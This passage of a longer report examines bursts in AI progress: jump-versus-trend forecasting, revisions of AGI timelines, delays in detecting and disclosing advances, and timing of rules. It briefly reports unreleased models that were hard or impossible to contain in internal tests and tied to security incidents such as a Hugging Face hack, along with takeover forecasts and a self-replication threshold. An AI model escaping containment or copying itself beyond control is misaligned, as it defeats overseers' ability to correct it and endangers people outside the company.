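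The hardware needed to reach a given level of performance also falls after a release. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. These small models were usually newer and more efficient, so retesting the original model would miss them. To track what becomes possible after a release, evaluators would have to retest the original with better tools, test the strongest models built from it, and check when much smaller models reach the same level.

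## What bursts do to timeline forecasts

Even if forecasters knew exactly how capable today's models are, they would still have to judge how fast the models will improve, and bursts make this harder. More bursts may arrive before AI reaches the capability level being forecast, and the effects of the latest burst are rarely clear at first.

### Steady progress with random jumps

Suppose a goal is 30 points away on an index such as the ECI. Steady progress of 10 points a year would reach it in three years. Now suppose steady progress adds only 6 points a year, but jumps of 16 points occur at random, once every four years on average. The jumps add an average of 4 points a year, so the mean rate is still 10.

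The arrival date now depends on the jumps. With no jumps, reaching the goal takes 30/6 = 5 years. One jump leaves 14 points for steady progress to cover, which takes 14/6, or about 2.3 years. Two jumps add 32 points, which is enough to reach the goal without any steady progress.

If the jumps are independent, the chance of no jumps in t years is e^(−t/4), and the chance of exactly one is (t/4) · e^(−t/4). Over the first 2.3 years, these chances are 55.8% and 32.6%, which leaves an 11.6% chance of two or more.

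| Jumps | Arrival | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more in the first 2.3 years | Before 2.3 years | 12% |
| Exactly one in the first 2.3 years | At 2.3 years | 33% |
| None until some time between 2.3 and 5 years | On the day of the first jump | 27% |
| None in 5 years | At 5 years | 29% |

After 2.3 years, steady progress has covered 14 points, so any jump completes the rest. From then on, the chance of still waiting is the chance that no jump has come, e^(−t/4), which falls to one half at the median wait of t = 4 · ln 2, or about 2.8 years. The average wait is longer, about 3.3 years, because a late jump often overshoots the goal and the extra points don't bring the date forward.

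Two forecasters could therefore agree on the long-run rate of progress and give almost the same median, even though one is certain of three years and the other gives five years a 29% chance.

In this model, after a year without a jump, 24 points remain but the median is still 2.8 years away, because random jumps don't become more likely as time passes without one. The median stays 2.8 years away for a little over two quiet years. Someone who published only the median would have to push the date back by a year every year, and would look consistently wrong until a jump brought the date forward.

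### A one-off gain or a new rate

The model assumes that forecasters recognise a jump when it happens. Suppose the goal is 30 points away and progress is 6 points a year, so the wait is five years when a burst begins. If the burst is a level jump of 6 points, 24 points remain and the wait falls to four years. If it is a slope change to 14 points a year, the rate of the reasoning models, the wait falls to 30/14, or about 2.1 years. The level jump shortens the wait by one year and the slope change shortens it by 57%, however far away the goal is.

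Nine months later, the index would have risen by 10.5 points in either case, so a forecaster who first checked it then couldn't tell which case applied. Averaging the two rates gives 10 points a year and a wait of three years, which is wrong in both cases. A better forecast would give both dates, with a probability for each.

In early 2025, forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI stayed on the faster trend, so many of those forecasts were too slow.

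The same question arose with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In July, Wiblin (2026) noted in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the model seemed to bring six months of progress in three months, but that progress over the next two months seemed to return to the old rate. He thought the likely cause was the model's unusually large size, and he expected a similar jump every year or two as companies acquired enough chips to train a new largest model. He also warned that two data points were too few to be sure. METR's data later suggested a lasting change. But if such jumps recur regularly, the long-run trend already includes them, and forecasters should react only to a jump that is earlier or larger than expected.

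The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, had to make this judgement in its August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, so the group treated the model as if it had arrived when that trend would have reached its score. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

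That correction, which treats Mythos Preview as a level jump, has a large effect. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2× and thought 20× would correspond to an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To get there, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. That is less than 9 months if each doubling takes two months, and about 15 months if each takes 3.5. Kokotajlo himself estimated five months per doubling, partly because he deferred to colleagues, and that gives a total of 21 months.

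### Trend lines, random breakthroughs and feedback

Extrapolating a trend is the simplest way to forecast, but the result depends on which period the forecaster uses. If the index usually gains 6 points a year and a burst adds another 6, it gains 12 that year. A forecaster who extrapolates from that year alone would expect the next 24 points to take two years, but at the usual rate they would take four.

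Extrapolating from a quiet or unrepresentative period causes the opposite error. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI. Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute. But she expected algorithmic progress of 30% a year, based largely on one paper about matching AlexNet's performance, and the retrospective puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% a year to a factor of 243.

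A model with random breakthroughs gives a more realistic range of dates, but its rates are hard to estimate. Suppose researchers have seen two large jumps in eight years. The 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one every 33 years to almost one a year. In the 30-point example, the chance of reaching the goal within three years could be anywhere from 9% to 93%. The estimate that about one benchmark improvement in fifty is exceptionally large doesn't help much, because it is a rate per improvement rather than per year.

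Feedback models assume that better AI speeds up research. Suppose progress starts at 10 points a year and becomes 20% faster after each 10 points. A goal 30 points away then takes 2.5 years instead of 3. If progress becomes 50% faster each time, it takes 2.1 years. These differences are small enough to be missed in noisy data, but they grow for more distant goals. A goal 90 points away takes 9 years without feedback, 4.8 years with the 20% speedups and 2.9 years with the 50% speedups.

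The AI Futures Project's results show how sensitive such models are. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, that expectation looked badly wrong. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put less than a 4% chance on the 1.7× speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November.

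In response, the group tried several methods of forecasting a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company with one would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
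| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much research speeds up with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full feedback model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line trend gives a date in 2027 without assuming any further acceleration. Most of the change from earlier forecasts therefore comes from the faster current rate and higher current ability, and feedback brings the date forward by only five to seven months. The feedback model's result is fragile because it comes from the few runs that predicted such a large speed-up. When the group also required a 1.2× speed-up in May 2026, which implies slower growth since then, the forecasts became later.

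The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since several depend on figures from one company over one year. In August, three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

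In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research completely, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after full automation until it produced superintelligence.

His reason is that the new evidence affects the three stages of the feedback loop unequally. Better AI recently added much more research labour than he had expected. The extra labour has also roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks but doesn't rule out a shortage later. He changed his mind only a little about the last stage, which is how much progress a given research effort brings. He notes that someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should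 change their mind about this stage instead, since progress must then have become easier for some other reason.

Some critics doubt that such models are worth much. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes the pseudonymous critic titotal, who recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The group replies that the alternative to modelling is intuition, and that using both is better than using intuition alone. A model at least makes errors easier to find. The assumption that failed in November was written down, so the modellers could tell what they had got wrong.

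### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This was faster than the group expected on average. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, though his median was already 2028. Other members expected slower progress, and the article suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

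In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided the actual rate of progress by the predicted rate for each of the scenario's measurable predictions. In February, they found that progress, averaged across categories, was about 65% of the scenario's pace. New data had raised their estimate to about 75% by July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

The scenario places the events of 2027 roughly 21 to 32 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would take 32 to 49 months, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would start around August 2027. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the dates at the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

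The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves counts as the prediction. There are two curves because the originally published graph contained an error.

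Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research was at only 17% of the predicted level. The scenario's side replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The objection was strong at the time, because research speed-up matters most to the scenario and drives its events of 2027. But by November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the earlier shortfall arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and it had little direct evidence in either case. A single pace multiplier can't represent a change like this, because it assumes that whatever is behind will stay behind by the same proportion.

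### Who underestimated progress most

In an October 2026 review, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with his own forecasts and those of superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI experts, company leaders and the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

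Todd's own forecasts on LEAP, a forecasting panel, predicted faster progress than most but were still far too low on some benchmarks. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April. Todd had predicted six hours and seemed on track to be right.

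The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

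Economic forecasts did better on some points. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

Much of Todd's scorecard may reflect one mistake rather than a dozen separate ones, because if general capability improves faster than expected, nearly every benchmark forecast will be too low at once. That mistake was the failure to believe that the faster trend would last. Anyone who expects fast progress will also look more accurate when judged on eighteen months in which progress stayed fast. If the burst had ended in mid-2025, the superforecasters might well have been the most accurate. The results are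 a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the old rate, but they don't show that superforecasters will always underestimate progress.

Todd also says he made the mistake of not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. This mistake is unrelated to predicting bursts.

### Whether the revisions were overreactions

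There is a clear standard for judging a forecaster who changes dates every few months. Their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Anyone who expects to become more confident next year should already be more confident now. Joe Carlsmith applies this to people who become much more worried about AI whenever a new model impresses them. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they expected it to be that good, they should have been that worried already.

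In the jump model, the chance of reaching the 30-point goal within three years starts at 53%. After one year, there is a 78% chance that no jump has arrived, which lowers the probability to 39%, and a 22% chance that at least one has, which raises it to 100%. The weighted average is still 53%. A sound forecaster will therefore usually make small changes in one direction and occasionally a large one in the other. Medians don't have to average out this way. In this model, the median arrival date moves back a year for each year without a jump.

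Overreaction to a burst should show up as forecast changes that later reverse, and underreaction as repeated changes in the same direction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April.

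| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's forecasts up to April 2025 look like underreaction. He moved his date earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in total. He initially discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. He later wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

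Kokotajlo's full record starts with a median of about 2070 in 2018. He then moved it earlier four times, later four times, and earlier twice more, including in November 2026. Ten coin tosses would switch between heads and tails at most twice only about 9% of the time. This hints that he adjusts too gradually, though coin tosses are a crude comparison for changes in a median, and a forecaster is more likely to announce a change than the lack of one.

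The moves in 2025 look more like overreaction. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030, a shift of about three and a half years. In the jump model, a year without a jump would account for only one year of that shift. Wiblin (2026) describes a similar swing across the field, in which short timelines spread after the first reasoning models appeared, but forecasts in the second half of 2025 became longer than they had been before those models.

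In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought time horizons to eight hours by August. Instead, they were doubling about every 135 days, about 50% faster than the historical rate but without a very large jump. The absence of a jump is evidence for later dates if a forecaster had counted on one. Kokotajlo discussed timelines with Greenblatt that month, broadly agreed with him and moved his own median to the end of 2029.

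But a slow half-year shouldn't have pushed forecasts beyond where they stood before reasoning models, because progress was still faster than it had been then. By April 2026, the group had reversed part of the change. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had lowered their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he now thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. At one doubling every four months, that judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

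The November revision was larger still, and all the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Whether this is an overreaction depends on how surprising the evidence was and how far they could trust it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a fast world, in which a report like METR's has a 50% chance of appearing by November, and an 80% chance to a slow world, in which it has a 3% chance. After the report, the probability of the fast world is

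(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 81%

Suppose that METR could also have been misled in the slow world, for instance by one unusually good model family, so that the chance of such a report there is 15%. The probability of the fast world then rises from 20% to only 45%, which is still a large increase but much smaller than the rise to 81%. Outsiders can't easily choose between the two figures without the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

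Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people are making both errors. He worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks many of the revisions were late corrections, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. He reports that Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

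Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He differs from the AI Futures Project by much less than the group's own forecasts have changed since August. At that time Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, gave even odds of one arriving before 2029.

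## How much warning a burst gives

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by a year or more between August and November 2026, which left anyone relying on them little time to adjust. How much warning people get depends on three intervals. The lead time runs from the first paper or prototype of a method to the burst it causes. The detection delay runs from the start of the burst until someone can show it in the data. The disclosure gap runs from when a company learns what a new model can do until the public finds out. A long lead time helps only if somebody recognises the method early, and the other two intervals use up the time it provides.

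### From the first paper to the burst

In the table below, the precursor is an early version of the idea that worked on a small scale, and the convincing result is the one that led rival groups to switch.

| Innovation | Precursor | Convincing result | Wide adoption | Precursor to result | Result to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image recognition | LeNet, 1998 | AlexNet, late 2012 | 2014 | 14 years | 2 years |
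| Transformers | Attention in translation, September 2014 | The Transformer, June 2017 | 2019 | under 3 years | 2 years |
| Self-supervised vision | Predicting how image patches fit together, May 2015 | MoCo, November 2019 | mid-2020 | 4.5 years | 7 months |
| Reasoning models | STaR, March 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | February 2025 | 2.5 years | 5 months |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* is the source of the date for LeNet, an early convolutional network. Attention lets a network weigh how much each word in a sentence matters for the next word it writes. STaR, by researchers at Stanford and Google, trained a model on its own worked solutions that had reached the right answer.

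The adoption dates are matters of judgement. By 2014, nearly every ImageNet team used deep learning, and by 2019 Transformers led the GLUE rankings. By mid-2020, Google, Facebook and DeepMind had competing self-supervised methods. Epoch AI counts every model released after 27 February 2025 as a reasoning model. This is a simplification, since a few later models such as GPT-4.1 answer directly, but it gives an idea of how fast the method spread.

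The precursors are easy to pick out only in hindsight. In 1998, LeNet was one of many ways to recognise images, and nothing in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet results pointed to it. Every team in those contests got at least 25% of the images wrong, and AI Impacts notes that the same would have been true in 2012 without AlexNet. For most people, useful warning therefore began with the convincing result and lasted between five months and two years. It was shorter in the two later cases, though four successes chosen in hindsight can't establish a trend.

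Some people expect much more warning before a new kind of AI, because it would need years of engineering. After AlexNet, the field took about seven years to develop mature software such as PyTorch, Google's specialised TPU chips, models with billions of parameters and a large supply of trained engineers. A different family of learning algorithms would presumably need its own versions of these.

But much of this work would carry over. Companies already have enormous clusters of AI chips and people who know how to spread a computation across them. They are also used to spending millions of dollars on one training run and to designing chips for one kind of algorithm, which few would have considered in 2012. So seven years is probably too long an estimate. Reasoning models spread in five months partly because developers could start from language models they had already trained. A method that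 couldn't use those models would take longer, and one that also ran badly on existing chips would take longer still.

### Whether people anticipated earlier jumps

The AI Impacts study of 38 technological trends recorded the size and circumstances of each jump, but it has no finding on how often people saw jumps coming. It mentions how to get warning of them only as a question that research should investigate. This section therefore relies on individual cases.

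Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a burst. They were so far above the earlier trend in explosives that extending the trend would have given no warning. A few physicists did have some warning. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, an essay on famous forecasting errors, quotes an account in which Enrico Fermi told Leo Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Four years later, Fermi was overseeing the first one. Szilard recalled that Fermi, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. That was high enough to justify preparing, and it isn't a bad forecast for something that then happened, though historians of technology often treat Fermi's remark as a blunder.

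Szilard warned the US government that year. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that he couldn't have said the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. People who understood the physics knew roughly what was coming, but not when it would arrive.

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, the AI Impacts follow-up, suggests two other places to look for warning. It found that most first versions were terrible, so the time to notice a new method is probably while it still does worse than the old one. Major advances also tend to follow a period of faster progress. For instance, explosively driven flash lamps from the Manhattan Project greatly increased the brightness of artificial light 15 to 20 years before lasers increased it much further. But according to the essay, technology in general was accelerating for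 most of the period it covers, which might explain the whole pattern.

Progress also sped up in the months before reasoning models appeared, but the speedup was smaller than the margins of error, so it would have been a very weak signal at the time.

### From the burst to its detection

Suppose the ECI has been rising by 6 points a year and a new trend of 14 points a year begins at the same level. The two lines separate by 8 points a year, so after four and a half months they are 3 points apart, which is a typical margin of error for one leading model. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. For the first four and a half months, a model on the new line could easily be mistaken for a good model on the old one.

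It takes longer to tell a faster trend from a level jump, because one high score fits both. A forecaster has to estimate the slope from the new models alone. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of that slope is

σ / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where t is each model's release date in years and t̄ is the average date. A margin of 3 points either way corresponds to a σ of about 1.8. If a new record arrives every two months, four models give a standard error of 4.9 points a year. That is too large to separate 14 from 6 by the usual standard of two standard errors. Five models, which take eight months to arrive, bring it down to 3.5, which is just enough.

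The real data fit this calculation well. The fifth record-setting reasoning model, o3-pro, came out in June 2025, nine months after o1-mini, and a line through the first five rises by about 14 points a year. But nobody could have fitted that line on the current scale at the time, because Epoch sets the scale partly by GPT-5's score, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August.

Epoch's report of a break came later still. Its data include a model that Google released on 17 December 2025, so Epoch can't have completed the analysis before then. The report therefore came at least 20 months after the estimated break in April 2024, and at least 15 months after the release of o1-preview. Because the date of the break is so uncertain, the delay from the break could be anywhere from 16 to 33 months.

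Even then, the evidence wasn't overwhelming. When Epoch AI resampled its record-setting models 2,000 times, a line with a bend beat a straight line in only about 80% of the samples on the stricter of its two tests. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI's fuller comparison of eight curves followed in April 2026, 19 months after o1-preview.

Statistical noise explains perhaps eight or nine months of the delay. The rest was the time it took to build a suitable index and run the test. METR had already said, in the March 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, that its trend might have accelerated in 2024. A forecaster willing to act on that tentative statement would have had a warning six months after o1-preview. Acting that early leads to more false alarms, as the simulations by Ho and colleagues showed.

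Single benchmarks don't avoid this delay. According to Epoch AI, they tend to saturate within one to three years, so a benchmark could be nearly saturated before a 20-month delay is over. Access to a company's private data doesn't remove the delay either. METR worked with Anthropic's private data, but its report on a speed-up since October 2025 came out 13 months after that date.

### From private to public knowledge

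Public scores cover released models, and companies usually have a newer one that they haven't released. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a seven-month delay puts public scores about 8 points behind the best private model.

A constant delay would only shift the public curve to the right, but a changing delay is worse because it alters the curve's slope. Suppose progress inside a company holds steady at 14 points a year, but over one year the company increases the time it keeps its models private from three months to nine. The public then sees only six months of progress in that year, so the public rate falls to 7 points a year. If the company returns to a three-month delay over the following quarter, the public sees nine months of progress in three months, a gain of 10.5 points. Outsiders would record a slowdown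 and then a burst, although the pace of research inside the company never changed.

The delay before a model's public release may now be growing. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff disagree about whether to release, or even train, future frontier models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security.

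"Far more powerful" could mean five points on the ECI or thirty. People worried about a model may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But some of the evidence is public. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other mathematical proofs. Mills also attributes several of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models. So a model can affect people outside the company before any of them can test it.

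Some insiders want companies to keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. Public benchmarks might then never measure the best models, and the disclosure gap could last indefinitely.

Leaks can shorten the gap between an advance inside a lab and public knowledge of it. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers considered a project called Q\* a possible breakthrough because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. Most readers had no way to judge whether the story mattered. OpenAI released o1-preview ten months later.

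Information can also be public for months without reaching the people who need it. The Hoover Institution argues that signs of DeepSeek's R1 were visible in Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity well before its release in January 2025 shocked American policymakers. DeepSeek had put a preview of the model online in November 2024. Hoover attributes the surprise to institutions often lacking the capacity to absorb such warnings and act on them. If so, more disclosure by AI companies would help less than expected unless somebody had the job of reading it.

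### Which early signs would have worked

**Small-scale results** would have given the longest warning. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, a Swiss team's convolutional network made about half as many mistakes as people when recognising German traffic signs. With STaR, a model with 6 billion parameters matched one about 30 times as large on a test of common-sense questions, two and a half years before o1-preview. The Transformer's value would have been harder to judge from small-scale results because its advantage grows with scale. Capsule networks are the obvious false alarm, and there must be many more among the thousands of promising papers that nobody followed up.

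The number of promising papers that don't lead to a burst limits early warning more than the reader's skill does. Suppose one promising result in a hundred leads to a burst, and a careful reader flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 promising results, the reader flags 8 that lead to a burst and 99 that don't, so a flagged result has only about a 7% chance of leading to one.

**Compute spending** is easier to track, and it gives warning when an advance needs an expensive input. Most of the work of building the first atomic bombs was obtaining enough enriched uranium and plutonium, so a spy who watched the factories would have learned more about timing than one who read physics journals. Clark (2025) says in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the key to AlexNet was using more data and more compute than anyone had before. But AlexNet ran on two graphics cards,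 so total spending would have given no warning of it. Total spending would also have given no warning of reasoning models, if DeepSeek really spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1.

Large budgets have also raised false alarms. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, yet it barely beat the old trend. Three years earlier, Microsoft and Nvidia had built a language model with 530 billion parameters. Epoch AI scores that model at 110, with very wide margins of error, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, at 111.

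**Movement of researchers** would have given about fourteen months' notice of reasoning models. Noam Brown, known for programs that play poker and Diplomacy, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and announced that he would try to generalize the reasoning methods used in such games. For deep image recognition, the sign came too late, because Google hired AlexNet's creators in 2013, after they had won the ImageNet competition.

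Hiring can be a misleading sign of a coming burst. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from its rivals by offering unusually high pay. Its next major model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, almost 20 points above Meta's best model of a year earlier but 6 below the record. A forecaster could have predicted from the hires that Meta would catch up somewhat, but would have been wrong to expect a burst at the frontier.

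Tracking AI companies' internal use of AI would have revealed only the acceleration of 2026, because AI did little of the research behind the earlier bursts. Anthropic's staff reported rapidly growing productivity gains months before METR published its estimate. But such reports are unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. A company that relied on its staff's impressions could have announced an acceleration that year when there was none. Records of finished work are more reliable, but they need to cover results as well as the amount of code.

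Forecasting markets and panels have mostly reacted to bursts instead of anticipating them, as Todd's review and the longer timelines of late 2025 showed. The stock market, with far more money at stake, was slow too. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download. The fall was also a false alarm, because demand for AI chips kept growing. A forecasting market can only cover questions that somebody thinks to ask, and before 2024 few people would have thought to ask when reasoning models would arrive.

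Two signs together are much more informative than one, if their errors are independent. In the example of the 1,000 papers, a second sign with the same error rates would raise the chance of a burst from 7% to 39%. But excitement about a method tends to attract researchers, money and optimistic forecasts together, so those three signs can easily be wrong at the same time. A better second sign is a rival laboratory reproducing the result, since a rival gains nothing from using its own compute on a method that doesn't work. DeepSeek did this for reasoning models about four months after o1-preview was released, but the faster trend had already begun by then.

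## How to time rules and safeguards

Proof of a burst can arrive more than a year after the burst begins, so waiting for it means acting late, but acting sooner will sometimes mean responding to noise. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this the "evidence dilemma". In a passage quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), the report says that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence on their risks is slow to emerge. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that acting on too little evidence also has risks.

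Governments and companies can act before the evidence is clear, agree on a threshold and act when AI crosses it, or give somebody the staff and powers to act at any time.

### Eighteen months at 14 points a year

New rules also take time to come into force. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would take 18 months to begin. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 ECI points a year, the best models will score 21 points higher by then, a gain slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Any time Congress spends passing the bill would add to this delay.

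| Progress per year | Rise over 18 months | Rise if passing the bill takes another year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points (before reasoning models) | 9 | 15 |
| 14 points (since reasoning models) | 21 | 35 |
| 20 points (rough rate, June–November 2026) | 30 | 50 |

Even if Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, most of its measures would have started around June 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher would probably exist by then, according to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts.

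The delay would hurt some measures more than others. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A liability rule doesn't have to mention any particular ability, so it shouldn't go out of date quickly. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and those evaluators would need tests suited to the models of 2028. Congress could impose the simpler duties at once and delay only those that need new staff.

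Drafting a law can be quick. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, was introduced as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, only seven weeks after the draft. The FRONTIER Act still wasn't law more than four months later.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Some safeguards work only if they are in place before the danger arises. Better security for model weights is one example, because it takes a long time to build and a company can't recall stolen weights. Waiting for proof of a burst adds further delay. If it takes 15 months to establish that a burst has happened and another 18 to put a rule into effect, models will have improved by about 38 points by then.

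Acting early risks regulating the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, records its own revisions. The 2023 version would have required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level first considered, didn't call for those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. It also stopped requiring a full round of tests every three months, because teams were running frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. A company can correct such mistakes by publishing a new version, but a legislature may take years to amend a law.

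Politicians often act just after a burst, when it has their attention. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in US policy debate after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. People who favour early action therefore have a reason to keep drafts ready. But a law written in response to one model may focus on whatever that model did best, which in this case was hacking.

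### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

If a rule takes effect only when AI crosses a threshold, people can debate it before they know whom it will affect. Until then, the rule imposes little burden and companies can prepare. But someone has to be able to tell when AI has crossed the threshold, and crossing it has to have consequences.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research. AI can cross it by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second route has several conditions:

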